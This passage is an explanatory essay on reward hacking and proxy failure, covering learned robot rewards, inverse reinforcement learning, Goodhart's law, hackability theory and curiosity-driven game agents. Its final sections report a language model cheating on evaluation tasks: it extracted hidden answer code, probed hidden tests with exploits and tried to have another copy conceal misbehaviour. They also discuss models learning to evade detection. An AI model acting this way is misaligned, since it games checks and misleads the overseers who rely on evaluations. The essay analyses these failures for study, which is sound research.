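A model that scores recordings accurately may do worse as a reward, because a policy in training changes its behaviour to get higher scores. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, calls robotics research on this question "largely undeveloped" and notes that claims of robustness come from each model's own authors. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested two reward models that other groups built.

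They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer while failing at the task in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
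| Robometer's progress estimate, with a cost for each step | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The second row follows the published recipe for training robots with Robometer, and is the only one that rewards predicted progress. The recipe ends an attempt once the estimated chance of success exceeds 0.6. In the drawer recordings that Luo and colleagues checked, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 per cent of real successes.

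The policy opened the wrong drawer more often even though Robometer didn't prefer that drawer. Most failed attempts got nowhere and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored much better than those, so training replaced some of them with wrong-drawer attempts. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β),

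where a larger β keeps the policy closer. Suppose, with made-up scores, that success gets 0.9, the wrong drawer 0.8 and other failures 0.2, and that β is 0.5. If the old shares are 17, 14 and 69 per cent, the new ones are about 37, 25 and 37. Success has the highest score and grows the most, but the wrong drawer also grows, at the expense of the other failures. The Tetris pause came out ahead in a similar way, since it needed only to score higher than losing.

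Luo and colleagues also used the formula before training to predict that a robot would learn to stack the wrong block in only one of three arrangements of blocks. As predicted, training raised the rate of this error from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. They also tried the drawer policies on a real robot, where training with Robometer raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

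Their remedy was to edit the video before scoring it, returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position. The upper drawer started partly open, so the edited video showed it that way throughout. Opening it further then earned no credit, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points in simulation. This removes credit for moving the wrong object, but it would not affect credit for elapsed time.

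### Would waiting pay?

Whether a robot gains by waiting depends partly on how the designers turn a progress estimate into a reward. ReWiND uses the estimate itself as the reward at every step and adds a bonus when the robot succeeds, which ends the attempt. Suppose rewards are not discounted and a robot has reached 0.8 with 100 steps left. If it stands still and the estimate stays at 0.8, it receives a total of 80. If it finishes in 10 steps, with the estimate rising evenly to 1, it receives 9.1 plus the bonus. Finishing therefore gives a higher total only if the bonus is more than about 71.

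TimeRewarder rewards the estimated change in progress from one frame to the next. If its estimates are accurate, standing still gives a reward of 0, and finishing gives 0.2 plus the bonus. Moving back and forth doesn't help either, because the gains and losses cancel out.

Both calculations assume that the estimate doesn't change while the robot is still. That may not be true of some models, because the demonstrations they learn from contain pauses. If a person hesitates for 20 frames of a 100-frame recording, the target t/T rises by 0.2 during the pause. According to Liang and colleagues, another model, RynnValue, learns to predict the seconds left in the task, and pauses affect its targets too. Its designers shuffle the frames and vary how they sample them to discourage the model from relying on time.

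Some evidence suggests that training on elapsed time harms performance. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) compares policies that learned with progress labels based on time to policies that learned with labels based on completed steps. On one set of test tasks, policies performed worse with the time-based labels than without them.

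Several groups have looked at how models score a robot that stops making progress. *Robometer* gives examples in which the progress estimate levels off or wavers when the robot stalls, and uses this to flag a failure. *Motus2* (2026) plots one successful and one failed attempt at each of four tasks. In the failures, the estimate rises, then falls once progress stops. Both papers show selected examples, so they don't establish how often the models score stalls correctly. Liang and colleagues describe two more systematic efforts. World Value Models trains on stretches of video whose frames it keeps, repeats or reverses. Of the training techniques in these papers, repeating frames comes closest to teaching a model that time can pass without progress. An accompanying benchmark of 800 recordings tests how models score hesitation and retries.

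The main test by Liang and colleagues mostly excludes waiting, because it scores only the moments when the state of the task changes. A model could raise its progress estimate during every pause without lowering its score. They did find a similar error when models compared two frames that showed nothing relevant to the task, as most models still reported progress.

All of these tests use recordings, in which the robot cannot respond to the score. The training experiments with ReWiND, TimeRewarder and *CriticHack* measured how often robots succeeded or moved the wrong object, which doesn't distinguish a robot that stood waiting from one that failed in another way. To find out whether a policy would learn to wait, researchers could train it on each kind of reward without the success bonus and count the steps it spent standing still.

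## What do these cases show about proxies for doing well?

The paused game of Tetris, the Pokémon agent that kept getting hurt so that it could heal, and the robot that opened the wrong drawer are all cases where a program found a poor way to raise a number that stood in for doing well. The causes differ, though. Learnfun picked up clocks as objectives because one recording fits many objectives, which is a problem of inference. The healing reward matched good play until an agent trained on it, which is a problem of optimisation. A Tetris player cares about the shape of the pile, which no byte in memory measures. This is a problem of representation, and it would remain even if the other two were solved.

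### One recording, many objectives

Working out a reward from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took a policy that they assumed to be optimal and worked out which rewards would make it so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their condition. If a₁ is the action that the policy takes, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

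(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each state. Each P is a table of the chances of moving between states after an action, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to more valuable states than the chosen action does.

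If every state has the same reward, c, then every state has the value c/(1 − γ). All actions therefore lead to equally valuable states, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy satisfies this, so a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal, however bad.

A frame counter rises by 1 on each frame whatever the player does, so a reward for its rise is the same for good play, bad play and no play. Learnfun still assigns such a counter almost the highest possible weight.

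Ng and Russell proposed ways of choosing among the rewards that fit the observed actions, such as preferring a reward that makes those actions much better than the alternatives, or preferring small rewards that are zero in most states. A clock would do as badly as possible on the first test, since it makes no action better than any other. But applying that test requires knowing what would have happened after different button presses. Learnfun never tries different presses, although the emulator would allow it.

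More recordings may not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified what remains unknown about a reward even with unlimited data. If two rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them. This is often harmless, because someone who only wants the best way to play the same game can use any reward that makes the same actions best.

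The problem arises in states the player never visits, where a reward that fits the demonstration can take almost any value as long as it doesn't give the player a reason to go there. Murphy's Tetris recording probably contained no position on the verge of being lost, so it was evidence that playing is better than pausing when the board is healthy, but almost no evidence about whether pausing is better than losing. A good player would seldom need to know this, but Playfun had stacked so badly that pausing and losing were its only options. Skalse and colleagues suggest for a similar reason that a learned reward should preserve the whole ranking of policies and not only the best ones, since many learning algorithms never find the best.

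The ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and all we can learn from the data is that its average reward is 1. The outcomes could be worth 1 each, or 0 and 2. If the first outcome happens nine times out of ten in a new environment, the average is still 1 if both outcomes are worth 1, but it falls to 0.2 if they are worth 0 and 2. Murphy avoided this problem because he used the same emulator for the recording and the run, but robotics researchers face it when they learn a reward in simulation and use it on a real robot.

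### Goals and mistakes

These results assume that the person in the recording plays optimally, or makes errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

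Many pairs give the same result. Here are four explanations of one recording of somebody playing Tetris well:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To complete lines | Tries to get it, with a few slips |
| To avoid completing lines | Tries to get the opposite of what they want, with a few slips |
| Nothing | Presses these buttons regardless |
| To press exactly these buttons | Takes whatever action is most rewarding at once |

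All four predict the same button presses in every position, so watching the player for longer or in other games wouldn't help tell them apart. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. The second explanation is only slightly more complicated than the first, since it reverses both the reward and the planner. The last two are probably simpler than any realistic account of a person's aims and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples from psychology, but present it as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

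They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these. They see "no reason for despair", because they hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward, together with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest. They argue that people must already share some such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's aims and errors.

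Murphy's rule that winning means a value going up is an assumption of this kind, because it relies on the player knowing how to play. If a very bad player made the recording, learnfun would build objectives from the mistakes in the same way.

### When a correlation stops holding

Even a correct conclusion about how people play can fail once a program acts on it. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. The matches in the last column are approximate.

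| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors in the score | Bytes that rose by chance between a few widely spaced frames |
| Extremal | The program reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Tetris objectives just before a loss |
| Causal | The program's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal | The frame counter during a pause |
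| Adversarial | An agent with different aims exploits the proxy | Perhaps the healing reward in Pokémon Red |

In the regressional variant, which has the simplest mathematics, the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same spread, an option with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2, because on average half of its score is error. Choosing it is still sensible, but the result will usually be worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this variant the easiest to deal with because a statistician can allow for the error.

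*Embedded Agency* attributes the extremal variant to "optimizing too hard", which takes a system out of the range where the proxy worked. Tetris doesn't quite fit that description, because Playfun reached an unusual position by playing badly, and pausing scored best only there. Weak optimisation can also take a program outside the conditions where its objectives made sense.

The causal variant fits the clock better. Time and progress rose together in Murphy's recording because he was playing while time passed. Pausing stops the play but not the clock. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar risk for learned rewards that score written answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward may come to favour length. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

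Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial variant with a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. The Pokémon agent did much the same when it sought out injuries to recover from. Whether the agent's behavior counts as adversarial depends on whether training on a reward gives an agent aims of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and judges the models in its experiments too weak to do so.

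### Two scores that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for whether a proxy could mislead. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, a program could move from π to π′ and improve its score while doing worse at what people actually want.

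Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. One proxy counts only the attic, and the other counts the attic and the bedroom:

| What the robot does | True reward | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the kitchen, and tosses a coin to decide on the attic | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

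The attic-only proxy ranks the first two rows in the wrong order, so it is hackable. The other proxy ties them. If the robot always cleans a definite set of rooms, this proxy never reverses the true ranking of any two choices, so it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

The coin changes that, because the third row is better than the first by the true reward but worse by the attic-and-bedroom proxy. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a program can choose any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. The result still holds when considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy.

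The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no program would ever encounter it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because solving climate change would be better than washing dishes but would earn less, yet a robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave alike. Playfun chooses from at most 40 moves in a round, so such a proxy could exist for it, but learnfun has no way of finding one.

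*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, which compares a program with an ordinary way of doing the task, called the base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times when people drive normally, but a policy that maximises it can leave commuters worse off than ordinary driving would.

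It is unclear whether the Tetris case meets this definition. Playfun completed no lines, and a competent person would have done better, but pressing buttons at random would probably complete none either. The definition also concerns the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and playfun's play was far from that.

### What a game needs to store

The programmers of Tetris had to store which cells were full, which piece came next and how much time had passed. They didn't need a number for how good the pile was, so the game doesn't store one.

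Some of what players value is in memory in a convenient form, like the level number in Super Mario Bros., but some is stored as a number that falls as the player does better, like the opponent's health in The Karate Kid. The quality of a Tetris pile is in memory only indirectly. A programmer can count the holes from the board's 200 cells, but an ordering compares one byte after another and can't count anything. In Color a Dinosaur, a child may want a picture that looks nice, and it is hard to see how any calculation from the game's memory would measure that.

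Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) faced a related problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They needed to summarise a game's screen for a program in a way that was compact, contained everything important and stayed stable during training. Game memory is stable, since the addresses keep their meanings, and it contains nearly everything important. It is less compact than it looks, because many of its 2,048 bytes are irrelevant. A learnfun ordering is much more compact but leaves out most of what matters.

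One of their methods trains a neural network to work out, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. The network therefore learns to represent what the agent controls. This representation would contain little about a clock, because the clock's value doesn't depend on the action. But it may also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect, such as the next piece in Tetris.

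The cleaning example gives a rough idea of how much a proxy can safely omit. Leaving out one room did no harm when choosing among definite sets of rooms, but leaving out two did, because together they were worth more than the room that remained. Skalse and colleagues also cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) for cases where each further improvement adds less value and takes more away from other things. Under suitable assumptions of this kind, optimising a proxy that covers only some of what matters can make the true reward arbitrarily low. A count of Tetris pieces has a similar weakness because it omits the shape of the pile, which determines how long the player can go on placing pieces.

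### Would better inference be enough?

Much of Murphy's trouble came from a weak method of inference, which could be improved. Replaying the game with different inputs, for example, would reveal the clocks. Other kinds of evidence could also help, since Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They caution that most sources have similar blind spots within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

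Asking people to compare pairs of attempts is one alternative to demonstrations. People's mistakes can help show how much better one attempt is than another. If a person always picks the better attempt, their choices show only which one is better. If they pick it 99 per cent of the time for one pair and 60 per cent for another, the frequencies also show that the difference is larger in the first pair. This works only if people's mistakes follow the pattern that the method assumes.

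*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is no longer hackable in the sense used by *Correlated Proxies*, meaning that the policy that scores best on the repaired proxy does at least as well as a reference policy. The strength of this guarantee depends on the reference policy. If it were random play in Tetris, a program that completed no lines could meet this standard.

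Inference also can't find an objective that a program has no way to express. Even a perfect inference method, if limited to learnfun's orderings, could not measure holes in the pile. In Pokémon Red, people wrote the reward themselves, so inference was not the problem. In their work on hackability, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

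That seems the better lesson from these cases. Better inference would have been worth doing because it would have removed a specific flaw from Murphy's objectives, the credit for waiting, but someone would still have had to watch the program play.

### Does enough search break any proxy?

A more pessimistic view is that any fixed proxy fails if a program searches hard enough for ways to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant partly support this view, arguing that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law is unavoidable because an inexact measure must diverge from the goal among the highest scores.

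A proxy can diverge from the goal without doing harm, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error, and finds that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge successes, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if a rare bug in a game adds a million points, almost all of the highest scores will come from the bug, even if the score measures ordinary play well.

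A proxy's success under light optimisation can therefore be misleading. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The other four showed no reward hacking, at least with the amount of optimisation in that study.

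Murphy's experiments provide little evidence for the pessimistic view. He found that more futures always seemed to improve the play, and playfun played both Tetris and Pac-Man worse because it searched too little. A much stronger search in Tetris might have found how to complete lines, which raise the score, or it might have found the bug that credits a new player with the demonstration's lines.

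### Games that lead the player on

Proxies sometimes work well because somebody designed the environment around them. Levels in Super Mario Bros. run to the right, and Pac-Man awards points for nearly everything the player should do. Burda and colleagues found a more striking example with agents that received no score.

Their agents learned from curiosity, which in this case means a reward for being unable to predict what comes next. A network f predicts a summary φ of the next screen x from the current screen and the action a, and the reward is the size of its error:

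reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

As the network learns to predict part of the game, that part stops being rewarding, and the agent has to find something new. Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game score only to measure the results. The curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when the summary was based on the agent's own actions, and in 70 per cent even when the summary came from an untrained random network.

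In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In an earlier study, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a curious agent got a little over 30 per cent of the way through the first level.

The agents also avoided dying, although nothing penalised it. Death sends a player back to the start, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so dying offers it little that is new. By contrast, playfun lost little by dying because it returned to play quickly. Burda and colleagues hid the end of each game from their agents, because that information can reveal the real aim. For example, an agent that gets one point for each step it stays alive can score highly in the Atari game Breakout. A constant reward makes all behaviour equally good only if play goes on forever,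 and if death ends the rewards, the agent earns more by surviving longer.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works because game designers are good at guiding players through a game, so seeking novelty often means making progress. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by comparing games that reveal new things at different rates. Outscoring random play is also a low standard, though in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random.

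Like a frame counter, a curiosity reward can keep accumulating when an agent makes no progress. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so the television remained rewarding, and learning to reach the goal slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached it consistently. In another experiment, curious agents played both sides of Pong and kept up longer and longer rallies, which eventually broke the emulator and made the game stop responding.

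A clock has the opposite effect because it is easy to predict. An agent rewarded for surprise would probably soon get little reward from a paused game of Tetris. It might not stack the pieces any better, though, since a messy pile may be just as surprising as a tidy one.

The help that game designers provide has limits. Tetris has a score, but playfun's random futures would rarely have completed the lines that earn most of the points. Towels and drawers provide no such help, because nobody designed them to show beginners how well they are doing.

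### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, a much more capable system caused a related problem for the people measuring it. METR, a non-profit research group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, on software tasks. METR reports the results as a 50 per cent time horizon, the estimated time that people need for tasks the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

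METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The time horizon then depended mostly on what to do with those attempts:

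| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting every case of cheating as a failure may underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these cases as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

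METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the post. It says this didn't change its conclusions, but also that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

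Passing a hidden test is a proxy for solving a task, just as a rising score is a proxy for playing well. The resemblance between Sol's cheating and the Tetris pause is fairly loose, because pausing was the best option left to a program doing badly by its own objectives. Sol's cheating is closer to the Pokémon agent's healing, because it could get the model a pass it hadn't worked for.

### What a toy case can support

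Playfun is a simple program with no language, no model of its users and no memory of earlier games, yet its behaviour looks like a refusal to lose. That is a good reason not to infer a motive from behaviour alone, whether in a Tetris program or a language model. Playfun also shows that a general rule for choosing objectives can produce a result its designer never considered, even when the code that runs the game has no mistakes. Anyone with the recording could trace the exact comparisons that led to a pause, whereas tracing a decision in a large neural network is far harder.

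Playfun's pausing of Tetris is not evidence about how often a modern model will cheat, or why. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect the rate, and playfun receives neither. Playfun also had no instruction against pausing, whereas some of what METR counted as cheating was the use of a strategy that the task disallowed. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Playfun does nothing comparable, so we can't assume that an explanation of the pause also explains the model's cheating.

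The toy case also can't settle whether such problems grow or shrink as systems improve, partly because no evaluator was checking playfun for misbehaviour. METR worries about what happens when developers keep training models whose misbehaviour they can currently see. If a future model showed much less of it, METR says it could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Detected cheating is itself a proxy for actual cheating, and training could reduce how much evaluators detect without reducing how much the model cheats. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could encourage the model to hide its intentions.
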